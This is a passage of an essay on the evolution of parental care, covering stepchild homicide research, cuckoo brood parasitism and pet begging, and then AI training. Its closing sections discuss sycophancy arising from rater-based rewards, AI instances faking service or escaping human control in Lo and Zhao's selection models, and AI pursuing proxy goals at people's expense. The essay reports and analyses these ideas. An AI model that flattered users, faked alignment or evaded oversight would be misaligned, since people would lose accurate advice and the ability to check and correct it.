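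Hrdy also notes that none of the supposedly indifferent mothers in eighteenth-century France were breastfeeding. Custom separated them from their babies before an attachment could form. Foundling homes probably also increased abandonment by offering desperate parents a place to leave a child.

### The dispute about stepchildren

If care depends on relatedness, step-parents should on average feel less of it than genetic parents. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson tested this with police and census records. They found that in Canada between 1974 and 1990, stepfathers beat to death about 320 of every million stepchildren under five each year, while genetic fathers beat to death fewer than three per million of their own children that age. The first rate is over 100 times the second, but such deaths were rare even among young stepchildren, at about one in 3,000 each year.

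Daly and Wilson thought that parental love makes people patient with small children, and that step-parents on average have less of it. They saw killings as the rare extreme of this much more common difference. They did not think that men had evolved to kill stepchildren as langurs kill rivals' infants. A man who kills his partner's child is likely to lose his partner and his freedom.

Critics challenged both the size of the difference and its cause. In 2000 Hans Temrin and colleagues reported that stepchildren in Sweden were at no greater risk than other children. Daly and Wilson replied that the analysis hadn't properly accounted for age. Babies are the children most likely to be killed by a parent, but few babies have step-parents, so the comparison made stepfamilies look safer than they were. When Daly and Wilson compared children of similar ages, they again found a higher risk for stepchildren.

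The philosopher David Buller argued that officials are quicker to suspect and record abuse when a stepfather lives in the home. This bias could well distort figures for bruises and neglect. The argument is less convincing for deaths because, as Daly and Wilson replied, officials would have to be missing an enormous number of killings by genetic fathers to produce such a large gap between stepfathers and genetic fathers.

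A British study in 2019 did more to reduce the original estimate. Gavin Nobes and colleagues used newer homicide records and better counts of how many children live with stepfathers, and found that young stepchildren faced about 16 times the risk that genetic children did. Stepfathers of small children tend to be young, and young men are more violent than older men. When the researchers allowed for the men's age, the figure fell to about six times. Stepchildren over the age of four were at no greater risk than genetic children.

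The extra danger to very young stepchildren seems to be real but much smaller than Daly and Wilson first reported, and nobody has shown that a lack of kinship causes the remaining danger. Men who join stepfamilies may differ in other ways, such as having a history of violence. Many also miss the child's first months, when contact does much to create attachment. Adoptive parents share no more genes with their children than step-parents do, yet most care for them devotedly. However, they have chosen to be parents, and agencies have usually screened them. The great majority of step-parents never harm a child. Relatedness may make care more likely without being necessary for it.

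### Telling conditional care from broken care

In most of the cases so far, the animal's caring mechanism was probably working as it evolved to. The tamarin that leaves her twins may raise her next pair, and a langur that kills one infant may defend another a year later. Their care depends on relatedness, the young one's prospects, the burden of care and the help available. An engineer who copied parental care faithfully would copy these conditions too.

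Sometimes parents neglect their young because the mechanism that produces care is damaged. In 1996 Jennifer Brown and colleagues described mice that lacked the fosB gene. The mothers gave birth and produced milk normally, but they left their pups scattered around the cage, and most of the pups died. The mothers had food and were safe, and they gained nothing from the loss. Damage also explains why the male mice stopped caring for pups after researchers killed their galanin cells.

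Early experience can also lead mothers to harm their young. Some captive rhesus monkeys drag, hit or crush their own infants. Dario Maestripieri swapped infants between abusive and non-abusive mothers at birth and followed the female infants until they had young of their own. About half of those raised by abusive mothers abused their firstborn, but none of those raised by non-abusive mothers did, even if their genetic mothers were abusive. This is good evidence that early treatment passes abuse from one generation to the next, though the number of animals was small.

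*Revisiting Infanticide in Non‐Human Primates* (Albert, Schiel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 years of research. Researchers had used the word "infanticide" for 135 cases by males and 53 by females. They had described another 82 cases of fatal harm by females, but only one by a male, as "abuse", "neglect" or "kidnapping". When all these cases are counted together, the difference between the sexes almost disappears. Albert and colleagues have a fair point about biased labels. But counting the cases together also groups an inexperienced female who carries off a baby and can't feed it with a male that kills a rival's infant, though the two have little in common except the death.

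Pathology and evolved strategy are hardest to tell apart in humans. Nautilus' *Human infanticide signals a lack of social support* describes a study of 110 Italian mothers who killed 123 of their children between 1976 and 2010. The study reported that the mothers who killed newborns had no mental disorder, and argued that the killings saved resources for children born in better conditions. The absence of a disorder is evidence against pathology, but it is only weak evidence for an evolved strategy, because fear, shame and isolation could also lead a healthy person to kill a newborn.

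A better test is to change the circumstances and see whether care returns. Eight days of contact made a large difference to the mothers at La Maternité, while good housing and plentiful food did not help the mice without fosB. The test isn't perfect, because care can also return when damage heals. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys, which grew up without mothers, often neglected or attacked their first infant but treated a later one better.

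A working mechanism can also fail when its environment changes. Hrdy argues that among nomadic foragers, a girl became fertile only once she had enough body fat, which she was unlikely to have unless relatives shared food with her. Those relatives would probably have helped with a baby too. In rich countries today, a girl can be well fed and fertile at 12 or 13 with nobody ready to help her raise a child, so her body fat no longer indicates that she has support.

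## How do cuckoos and other impostors exploit care?

The common cuckoo doesn't build a nest or feed its chicks. A female lays about eight eggs a season, each in the nest of a smaller bird, which in the fens of eastern England is often a reed warbler. Biologists call the cuckoo a brood parasite, an animal that leaves other parents, of its own or another species, to raise its young.

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how cuckoos exploit warblers. The female cuckoo comes to the nest in the late afternoon, when the warblers are more likely to be away. In less than ten seconds, she removes one of their eggs and lays her own in its place. Her egg needs a day less incubation than theirs, so her chick hatches first. A few hours later, still naked and blind, it pushes the warblers' eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The warblers feed it for about 20 days in the nest and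 for two more weeks after it leaves, while it grows to six times their weight.

The cuckoo chick needs the warblers to treat it as their own and to bring it enough food. Acceptance depends on cues of identity and feeding depends on cues of need. An impostor can succeed with one kind of cue and fail with the other.

### How one chick gets the food of four

Reed warblers bring a lone cuckoo chick about as much food as they bring four chicks of their own. In 1998, Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether the cuckoo's size was the reason by replacing warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. The warblers accepted these chicks but fed them much less than they would feed a cuckoo, and about as often as they would feed a single warbler chick.

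The cuckoo's call was a better candidate. One warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, and a whole brood about 3.6 times. A blackbird or thrush chick calls about once a second, but a cuckoo chick calls 5.6 times. To human ears, the cuckoo sounds like a nest full of hungry warblers. When the researchers played cuckoo calls through loudspeakers beside warbler nests that held a single blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers now fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect.

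To check whether any extra noise would have made the parents work harder, the researchers also played calls at nests where warblers were raising their own broods. The calls of a single warbler chick made no difference, but those of a cuckoo or a whole brood made the parents bring more food. Davies, Kilner and Noble concluded that the cuckoo gets enough food by sounding like a brood.

A cuckoo chick calls much faster than a brood of warblers does. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, found that warbler parents judge hunger by combining the sight of open mouths with the sound of calling, which together give them more information about the chicks' need than either does alone. The cuckoo has only one mouth to show where a brood has several, so it makes up the difference by calling faster.

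A made-up feeding rule shows how this could work. Suppose warblers make 3 visits an hour for each open mouth, plus 5 for each call per second. With the real call rates, the visits come to:

four warbler chicks: 3 × 4 + 5 × 3.6 = 30

one cuckoo: 3 × 1 + 5 × 5.6 = 31

one blackbird chick: 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 8

A cuckoo would get 21 visits if it called only as fast as a warbler brood. Kilner and her colleagues therefore argue that the cuckoo exploits the way warblers weigh what they see and hear, and they dropped the idea that it mimics a brood.

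Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, ruled out two other explanations for the chick's fast calling. The calling varies with hunger and serves only to get food, so it isn't a way to stop the warblers from rejecting the chick. A cuckoo also doesn't need more food than a brood of warblers, since it grows about as fast as four warbler chicks together and more slowly than a blackbird chick. The cuckoo's bright red mouth seems to matter less than biologists had supposed. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of nestling robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, and the parents gave them no extra food.

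A cuckoo chick gets its warbler hosts to bring only about as much food as an average brood would get, although warblers will work harder for a while if researchers add chicks to their nest. Davies suggests that a chick may not benefit from depending on a feeding rate its hosts can't keep up. Some hosts feed a foreign chick less than an average brood. Rivers and colleagues (2014) found that Bell's vireos fed a lone cowbird or blackbird chick significantly less than a brood of four vireos.

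Arnon Lotem, a zoologist at Tel Aviv University, suggested that warbler chicks don't call like cuckoos because they would have to share the extra food. Suppose faster calling brings four more insects to the nest but uses up as much energy as two insects provide. A lone cuckoo gains two insects overall. A warbler in a brood of four gets only one of the extra insects on average, so it ends up one worse off.

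Kinship may also restrain warbler chicks, since they have siblings in the nest to harm and a cuckoo doesn't. In *Manipulative begging by parasitic cuckoo nestlings and paradoxical host behaviour*, Tomas Redondo pointed to magpies, whose chicks grow up beside great spotted cuckoos of similar size. Both have to share, yet the magpies beg modestly and according to need, while the cuckoos beg much more whatever their need. This suggests that kinship explains the difference. But Rivers and colleagues (2013) found that red-winged blackbirds, which are not parasites, begged about as hard as parasitic cowbirds when both grew up in the same kinds of nest, so hard begging isn't always a special adaptation to parasitism.

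### Identity and need

In the 1998 experiment, reed warblers accepted blackbird chicks as their own but fed them too little. They accepted the chicks because a reed warbler identifies its young by little more than their presence in its nest, and underfed them because the chicks gave too weak a cue for need. Recordings played from a loudspeaker beside the warblers' real young got those broods more food than their hunger called for.

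Mistaking identity also does more harm than overestimating need. A warbler that mistakes an impostor for its own chick loses all its young and spends five weeks raising an unrelated bird, whereas one that overestimates its chicks' need only wastes some food and effort. We might therefore expect hosts to check identity more carefully than need, and with eggs they do.

### Why check the eggs but not the chick?

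Reed warblers learn what their own eggs look like and often throw out ones that differ. In experiments with model eggs, they rejected poor imitations at 69% of nests but accepted 97% of good ones. Accepting good imitations can be the better choice, because a warbler that tries to reject them may throw out its own eggs by mistake.

Davies and his colleagues compared what reed warblers gain by accepting a cuckoo's egg and by trying to remove it. A reed warbler's nest normally has four eggs, and a visiting cuckoo leaves three of them plus its own. If the warblers accept the cuckoo's egg, they raise none of their own young. If they try to remove it, they pick the wrong egg 30% of the time and again raise none. The other 70% of the time they remove the right egg but break an average of half an egg of their own, which leaves 2.5. On average, then, trying to remove it saves 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 of their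 own eggs. In a nest no cuckoo has visited, the habit of removing an odd egg lowers the average from 4 to about 3.6.

| | Cuckoo has laid | No cuckoo has laid |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Remove the odd one | 1.75 | 3.6 |

If cuckoos lay in a share p of nests, the two policies do equally well when

4(1 − p) = 3.6(1 − p) + 1.75p

which gives p of about 19%. Below that, warblers raise more young by trusting every egg. Cuckoos laid in 22% of nests at the study site in 1985 but only 9% the next year, and the figure for Britain as a whole was 6%. So accepting a good imitation is usually the better bet. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, which made parasitism much more likely from the warblers' point of view, they rejected good imitations 56% of the time.

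Warblers raise cuckoo chicks even though the chicks look nothing like their own. In 1993 Lotem argued that learning to recognise chicks could be worse for a warbler than never learning. A warbler might learn what the chicks in its first brood look like and reject any different chick from then on. This works if the first brood is its own. But if a cuckoo chick has taken over that first nest, it is the only chick the warbler sees, and the warbler will reject its own young for the rest of its life.

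Say that cuckoos take 20% of nests, that an untouched nest produces four young, and that a pair which throws out a cuckoo chick has time to raise one more chick on average. (By then the cuckoo has usually destroyed the original brood.) Compare a bird that learns with one that accepts every chick, in any later season:

- In 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), the first brood was its own and the later nest has a cuckoo. The learner gains 1.
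- In another 16% (0.2 × 0.8), the first brood was a cuckoo and the later nest has its own young. The learner loses 4.
- In the remaining 68%, the first and later nests are of the same kind, and both birds raise the same number.

The learner is worse off by 0.16 × 4 − 0.16 × 1 = 0.48 young per season. The two kinds of case are equally common whatever the rate of parasitism, so in this simple version learning helps only if getting rid of a cuckoo is worth more than a whole brood, and it hardly ever could be.

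Learning is much safer with eggs, because a bird nearly always sees its own eggs beside the cuckoo's. At worst, it learns both and keeps accepting both. Learning is also safer when host and parasite chicks grow up together. Parasites that share the nest with their hosts' young are more likely to resemble them, as would be expected if those hosts can tell chicks apart.

American coots can learn to recognize the wrong chicks as their own. Coots sometimes lay in each other's nests, and a parent judges later chicks by comparing them with the first to hatch. When Daizaburo Shizuka and Bruce Lyon made sure that the first chick came from another coot's egg, parents rejected their own chicks. This is unlikely to happen in nature, because coots seldom lay in another's nest until it already has some eggs.

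Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, doubts that Lotem's argument explains much about real hosts. The argument assumes that birds learn to recognise their young, yet in many species first-time breeders already reject foreign eggs, which suggests that some recognition is innate. Grim prefers a simpler explanation, that hosts good at rejecting eggs rarely meet a cuckoo chick, so selection hardly favours a defence against chicks. For example, if cuckoos lay in 20% of nests and hosts remove 70% of the cuckoo eggs, only 6% of nests ever contain a cuckoo chick.

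I think Grim's objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out Lotem's explanation. One way of recognising chicks could be a bad idea, as Lotem argues, even if selection for any way of recognising them is weak, as Grim argues.

### Hosts that reject the chick

Langmore, Hunt and Kilner showed in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* that superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds, sometimes abandon a cuckoo chick and can then nest again. Biologists had long thought that hosts never rejected cuckoo chicks.

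Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, explain how fairy-wrens avoid Lotem's trap. The birds' main cue is a lone chick in the nest. A cuckoo chick is always alone because it gets rid of the others, and a bird can notice that there is only one chick without learning what its own chicks look like. Fairy-wrens sometimes have a single chick of their own, so they also respond to how the chick looks and sounds, and to how likely cuckoos are to be nearby. Some reed warblers abandon chicks that take unusually long to leave the nest, which also doesn't require them to recognize their own chicks.

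Gerygones, also small Australian birds, do even better. Researchers in two studies filmed them picking up living cuckoo chicks and throwing them out of the nest. In one study, the birds did this almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched, before it could harm their own young. They made no mistakes in that study, though the sample was small, but made some in the other. Gerygones accept cuckoo eggs, perhaps because the eggs are dark and hard to see inside a covered nest. They therefore meet many cuckoo chicks, and Grim would expect a defence against chicks to evolve under these conditions.

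Cuckoo chicks have evolved ways to overcome this kind of defence. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos, whose newly hatched chicks call like the young of their usual host, the fairy-wren. When researchers moved some to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, the chicks' calls gradually changed to closely resemble those of young thornbills.

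### When refusing brings punishment

The brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite, leaves some of its hosts' young alive, so it can punish hosts that refuse its eggs by destroying their nests. Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested this idea by removing newly laid cowbird eggs from some warbler nests and leaving them in others. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wiseguys with Wings* reports that, among nearly 200 nests, 56% of those that lost the cowbird egg were later destroyed, compared with 6% of those that kept it.

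Mongabay's *Birds exhibit mafia-like behavior as nest enforcers* (2007) reports that no nests were damaged when the researchers kept cowbirds out, so other predators are unlikely to have caused the damage. Accepting the cowbird egg benefited the warblers, since those that kept it raised more young than those whose nests had lost it.

Cowbirds have another reason to wreck nests. A pair that loses its eggs builds again, which gives the cowbird a new nest to lay in. Cowbirds laid in 85% of rebuilt nests. They also damaged 20% of the nests that they could reach but had not laid in. This "farming" could account for some of the destruction, but the much higher figure after egg removal suggests that retaliation adds to it. Like the imaginary lamb that bleats for a predator, a cowbird can retaliate without any idea of punishment, as long as its habits leave hosts worse off when they reject its eggs.

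The threat of retaliation works only on hosts that can raise some of their own young alongside the parasite. A reed warbler with a cuckoo in its nest will raise none of its own, so Davies doubts that common cuckoos could enforce acceptance. For hosts that do raise some young, *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* describes models in which host and parasite behavior can cycle, with retaliation evolving when many hosts reject the parasite.

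### Why the defence is never finished

Cuckoos and their hosts are in what biologists call an arms race, in which better defences in hosts select for better trickery in cuckoos, and vice versa. There is good evidence for this. Birds that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in small holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject eggs that look unlike their own. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports that cuckoos with the best imitations of their hosts' eggs use hosts that reject 60–100% of foreign eggs, while the hosts of cuckoos with poorer imitations reject 0–40%.

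Hosts might not evolve a perfect defence. As more hosts reject cuckoo eggs, cuckoos become rarer. Once cuckoos lay in fewer nests than the threshold, which was 19% for the reed warblers, hosts that accept every egg do better again. The population can therefore remain a mix of hosts that reject and hosts that accept.

Individual birds can also become less wary. Between 1985 and the mid-1990s, parasitism at Wicken Fen fell from 22% of reed warbler nests to between 2% and 6%, and the share of nests where the warblers rejected poor imitations of their eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies thinks this decline in rejection was too fast to be genetic, so the birds were probably responding to how many cuckoos were around.

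Other hosts may have had too little time to evolve defences. Dunnocks accept the cuckoo's pale brown, spotted egg even though their own are plain turquoise. In North America, cowbirds spread as people cleared the forests. Grassland birds that have lived with cowbirds for longer reject their eggs more often than forest birds that met them recently. A parasite can also switch to a host with weaker defences once its old host becomes too good at spotting it. Davies concludes that some hosts are still evolving better defences, while others would get no net benefit from being more suspicious.

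An AI that cared for people would face the same choice about how suspicious to be. If it demanded strong evidence that a plea for help was genuine, it would turn away some people in real trouble. If it demanded none, anyone could exploit it. The right balance would depend on how common impostors were, and the impostors would adapt to whatever test it used.

### Cues stronger than the real thing

Some cues attract care more strongly than anything a parent's own young provide. Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent made model eggs, slightly larger and more finely speckled than real ones, that herring gulls preferred to their own. Biologists call an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one a "supernormal stimulus".

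A gull's preference for bigger, more speckled eggs could survive because the gull only needs to prefer eggs to stones, and perhaps healthy eggs to poor ones. If "bigger and more speckled" picks out the right objects among everything a gull normally finds in its nest, a gull with this rule does as well as one with an exact picture of an egg. The two gulls would choose differently only when someone makes an egg that no gull could lay. Davies points out that cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than their hosts' eggs, so a perfect copy may not be the best egg for a cuckoo to lay.

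Chicks exploit exaggerated cues too. The chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, has a patch of bare skin on each wing that is the same colour as the inside of its mouth. It displays these patches while begging, which makes it look like several open mouths and gets it more food. The common cuckoo chick uses sound to make up for having only one mouth.

However, an exaggerated stimulus works only if it suits the animal receiving it. In *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird*, Gloag and Kacelnik played cowbird calls to house wrens, whose chicks sound different. The wrens fed their young more often, and so did great tits, which aren't hosts of this cowbird. But in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played common cuckoo calls to barn swallows in north-eastern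 China, and males fed their chicks less often than when the speaker was silent or playing swallow calls. Females also fed them less often for one of the two types of cuckoo call, and no more often for the other.

The researchers had expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding, and they clearly did not. The drop in feeding is less certain. The silent hour always came first, and the cuckoo recordings were a little quieter than the swallow ones, so neither comparison is perfect. Barn swallows are rare hosts of the common cuckoo, and they may respond little to a call that works well on reed warblers.

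### Pets, and a cry inside a purr

People who care for pets haven't been tricked about what the animals are, unlike a bird raising a brood parasite's chick. Puppies and kittens share the baby features that Lorenz described, and many people find them cuter than a newborn. Even among babies, cuteness isn't a reliable guide to need. When Anthony Volk and his colleagues showed adults photographs of the same infants at different ages, the adults rated them less cute just after birth than at six months, though newborns are more helpless.

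In 1997 the psychologist John Archer compared pets with cuckoos. He argued that pets get food and shelter by triggering responses that evolved mainly for children, and that owners may give them resources that could have gone to relatives. The comparison has some force if only genes count, but it describes the owner less well, because the owner knows the dog is a dog and loves it anyway. A reed warbler presumably never gets to choose whether to raise a cuckoo. Dogs and cats have also given people something in return by guarding homes and catching mice.

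So pets don't have to pass as our own young, but they can still exaggerate their need. Karen McComb and her colleagues studied this in 2009, after McComb noticed that her cat woke her with an unusually insistent purr. They asked owners to record their cats purring while asking for food and at other times, then played the recordings at the same volume to 50 people. Even people who had never owned a cat tended to judge the food purrs more urgent and less pleasant.

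The food purrs contained a high-pitched sound similar in frequency to a human baby's cry. When the researchers removed only that sound from the recordings, listeners found the purrs less urgent, which is good evidence that it makes the purr hard to ignore. The study measured what people thought of the sound, not how much they fed their cats, and the similar pitch doesn't prove that the purr works by triggering a response to babies. McComb suggested that cats learn to exaggerate the cry when they find that it works on their owner.

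When warblers mistakenly care for a cuckoo chick, the chick benefits, while the warblers and their lost young are harmed. Care can also harm the animal that receives it, even when the carer loves it and has identified it correctly. For example, an owner who always gives in when a cat begs for food may end up with an overweight cat.

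## Does anything in AI training do the work that kinship did in evolution?

Kinship made the survival of the young part of animal parents' own genetic success, without anyone having to measure how the young were doing. A cat's owner has no such genetic link, and can overfeed the cat for years because its poor health does nothing to change the owner's habit. An AI also shares no genes with the people it serves, so their welfare can shape it only if something in its training, or in how people choose between AI systems, depends on how well those people are doing.

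### How the two processes compare

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likens the training of one model to the development of a single organism. It likens natural selection to the later stage, when developers, customers and regulators decide which models people use, copy or ban.

| | Parental care in animals | Training one AI model | Choosing between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene is | The numbers in a network | Which models stay in use |
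| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, through the reward function | Developers, customers and regulators |
| What links the caregiver's success to the recipient's | Shared genes | Whatever part of the score depends on people's welfare | People's readiness to keep a model that helped them |
| Number of rounds | Thousands of generations or more | Many thousands of small steps | A few a year at most |
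| Cost of an error | Some young die and the habit becomes rarer | A low score and a small correction | Harm to anyone who uses the model |

Training is much faster than evolution. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* puts the difference in calendar time at four to five orders of magnitude or more, since mammals usually need thousands of years to develop a noticeable new trait. Training also wastes less, because a network keeps the result of every training step. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) points out that the animals of one generation go through billions of steps of learning and lose everything they learned when they die, while selection only slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits.

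### What the score counts

Through kinship, a parent's evolutionary success depended on what eventually happened to its young. If a meal quietened a chick but later killed it, the parent had one fewer descendant, however contented the chick had seemed. When people rate an AI's answers, the score usually depends on what they think just after reading them, so it doesn't change if the advice turns out badly a month later.

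*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that developers typically train on preferences from single interactions, which is when AI that seeks a relationship with its user appeals most. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) reports that human raters, and the models that imitate their judgements, sometimes rated a well-written answer that confirmed someone's beliefs above an accurate one. The resulting behaviour, which AI researchers call sycophancy, is telling people what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them.

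An equation from evolutionary biology shows how sycophancy could spread though nobody intends it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that traits nobody had targeted can spread during training in the way the Price equation describes. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to score higher. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and flattering answers score 0.6 on average while frank ones score 0.5. If each round of training copied answers in proportion to their scores, the flattering share would rise to about 55% after one round and 86% after ten. Real training adjusts a network instead of copying answers, so the speed would differ, but the direction would be the same.

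The equation also implies that training favours caring answers only if they score higher than answers that merely please. Relatedness automatically linked parents' care to their reproductive success, whereas developers have to create the link between care and score. This is easiest when the outcome soon becomes clear, as when a program either runs or fails, and harder with advice about a marriage.

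### When helping people helps an AI to spread

People's choices between AI models could create another link. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model of when he would be right.

The argument in *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) relies on a result about risk. Brennan, Lo and Zhao imagine many copies of an AI agent that must all choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations the environment rewards the task, and in 20% it rewards the rule. Copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but if every copy does that, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards the rule. In the long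 run, the population grows fastest if 80% choose the task and 20% the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time instead of 80%.

Lo and Zhao apply this to AI systems that people can rescue. They divide the AI population into instances, each using a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one round of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. An instance "reproduces" when the money and attention it attracts support more instances in the next round.

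A self-directed instance spends all it earns on making more instances. An aligned one spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health, so in a normal generation it leaves fewer successors. But in each generation there is also a probability p that a shock, such as a flaw in the shared software or a loss of power, disables every instance in the lineage. People then restore some of them. They restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. The difference between these probabilities is

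r = 2s − 1

which is 0 if people help indiscriminately and 1 if they never make a mistake.

People may also reward instances in normal times. Let B be the size of the reward as a share of normal earnings. Lo and Zhao prove that, if people do better than chance, selection favours a fully aligned lineage when

rB ≥ c

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. If the service costs 10% of earnings and people's accuracy is 90%, r is 0.8 and the reward must be at least 12.5% of earnings. At 60% accuracy, r is 0.2 and the reward must be at least 50%.

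Even without such rewards, helping people can be worthwhile as insurance. Suppose shocks occur in 5% of generations, the service costs 10%, people's accuracy is perfect and the lineage can't restore itself. If f is the share of aligned instances, the lineage grows fastest in the long run at the f that maximises

0.05 log f + 0.95 log(1 − 0.1f)

The best share is one half. An entirely self-directed lineage would disappear at the first shock, and an entirely aligned one would pay too much for its insurance. In general, the best share without rewards is

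f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r

where a is the lineage's own capacity to restore its instances, relative to people's. (If the result is negative, the best share is zero, and if it is above one, the best share is one.) With the same shocks and costs, the formula gives these shares:

| People's accuracy | AI's own capacity to restore itself, relative to people's | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
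| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 14% |
| Below about 74% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | Above about 0.53 | 0% |

So Butler was right only under certain conditions. If people restore every AI lineage alike, a lineage can depend completely on them and still gain no advantage over other lineages by helping them. Even if aligned instances made humanity richer and better at repairing AI, self-directed lineages would benefit just as much without helping.

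### How the incentive can disappear

Lo and Zhao show several ways in which AI could lose this incentive to help. A lineage might put resources into repairing itself. Once self-repair protects it more than serving people does, selection switches abruptly from favoring service to favoring self-repair. Growth in the number of instances can have the same effect without any new technology, because a fixed amount of human help is divided among more of them.

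People may also stop distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful AI, because checking takes effort and, if everyone shares the benefits, those who leave it to others do better. This is the least convincing part of the model, since it treats careful checking as an inherited human trait that selection can eliminate. Governments can pay inspectors long before human evolution has any effect, though someone still has to fund the checks.

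Occasional help from people may also be too little to favour aligned AI. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. When AI could not restore itself and people gave no rewards in normal times, selection favoured enough aligned behaviour to meet their condition for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward of 20% of earnings raised this to 36.4%. The results suggest that occasional rescue is a much weaker incentive than regular reward, but the percentages aren't probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the real values.

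People could instead limit the copying of instances that they judge to be self-directed. Suppose they misjudge 10% of instances, and an instance loses 10% of its successors by really serving people, 15% by faking service and 20% by escaping people's control. Selection then favours real service only if the penalty for being judged self-directed removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's successors. A smaller penalty favours self-direction. A larger one favours faking, because honest instances are sometimes penalised by mistake, while successful fakers never are.

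The effect may not last once the controls end. If people then help both types of AI equally, and serving people reduces the fully aligned type's fitness by 5% per generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

In Lo and Zhao's model, "aligned" describes only what an AI instance does. An aligned instance may help people without caring about them, much as a shopkeeper serves customers who can pay. A baby can't reward its mother for care or punish her for neglect, but her care still helps pass on her genes because the baby shares them. In the model, people's accuracy takes the place of relatedness only while AI needs something from them. Hinton wants AI to care for people even when it no longer needs them, but this substitute for kinship fails in that case.

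### Breeding AI that people like

Dogs are not our kin, but most of them are friendly to us. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training an AI is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection, because developers choose the text, the tasks and the rewards. It reports that dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and a strong oxytocin response to human faces. Human Progress argues that blind selection tends to produce selfishness, while dog breeders selected ruthlessly against aggression. It adds that some breeds are aggressive towards other animals because breeders wanted them to be.

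The philosopher and systems theorist Francis Heylighen is more hopeful still. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that organisms strive to survive because natural selection eliminated those that didn't, whereas language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts. He concludes that they lack the motive to preserve themselves or dominate people. This is a good reason not to assume that every AI will fight for its life as an animal would. It is less reassuring about competing AI agents, because a system that behaves in ways that get it copied can become more common without any drive to survive, as Lo and Zhao's model shows.

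Breeders can also get traits they didn't select for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing them only for tameness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* recounts that within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts. An unwanted trait in an AI might be harmful, so the paper recommends that developers look for such traits throughout training, not only at the end.

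The trait that worries me most in the comparison with dogs is likability, which people select for by keeping the AI systems they like. The breeding essay gives the example of a chatbot that goes along with a distressed user's delusions. It attributes this failure to the training objective, since developers also want people to enjoy using the chatbot.

Unlike domestication, kinship didn't select for pleasing the one being cared for. A toddler who screams when her mother carries her away from a road can't switch to a more agreeable mother, and selection favoured parents whose children survived, even if those parents sometimes made them cry. A user who dislikes an AI's refusal, however, can switch to another AI the same afternoon. Domestication is therefore a plausible way to make AI friendly, but a poor way to make it willing to do unwelcome things for someone's good.

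Dogs also remain weaker than their owners, who feed them, restrain them and decide whether they breed. Nobody has bred an animal more capable than its breeder. The essay describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that replace people with ideal owners, who love them and play with them more than any person could. These dogs would still have the liking for owners that breeding gave them, but they would not value the actual people who bred them.

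### Is evolution evidence about AI at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, see evolution as a warning. In the breeding essay's summary of their argument, evolution selected people purely for reproduction, yet people are happy to use condoms. Selection produced desires that usually led to children, and contraception later let people satisfy those desires without having children. An AI might likewise score well in training because it wants something that usually goes with a high score, then pursue that thing at our expense once it has new options.

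The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks this precedent tells us very little. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he argues that selection shaped people's values only indirectly. It changed genes, the genes built a brain with certain rewards, and each person's values then formed through learning. Training adjusts the AI's own network directly, so it is more like a person's learning than like evolution.

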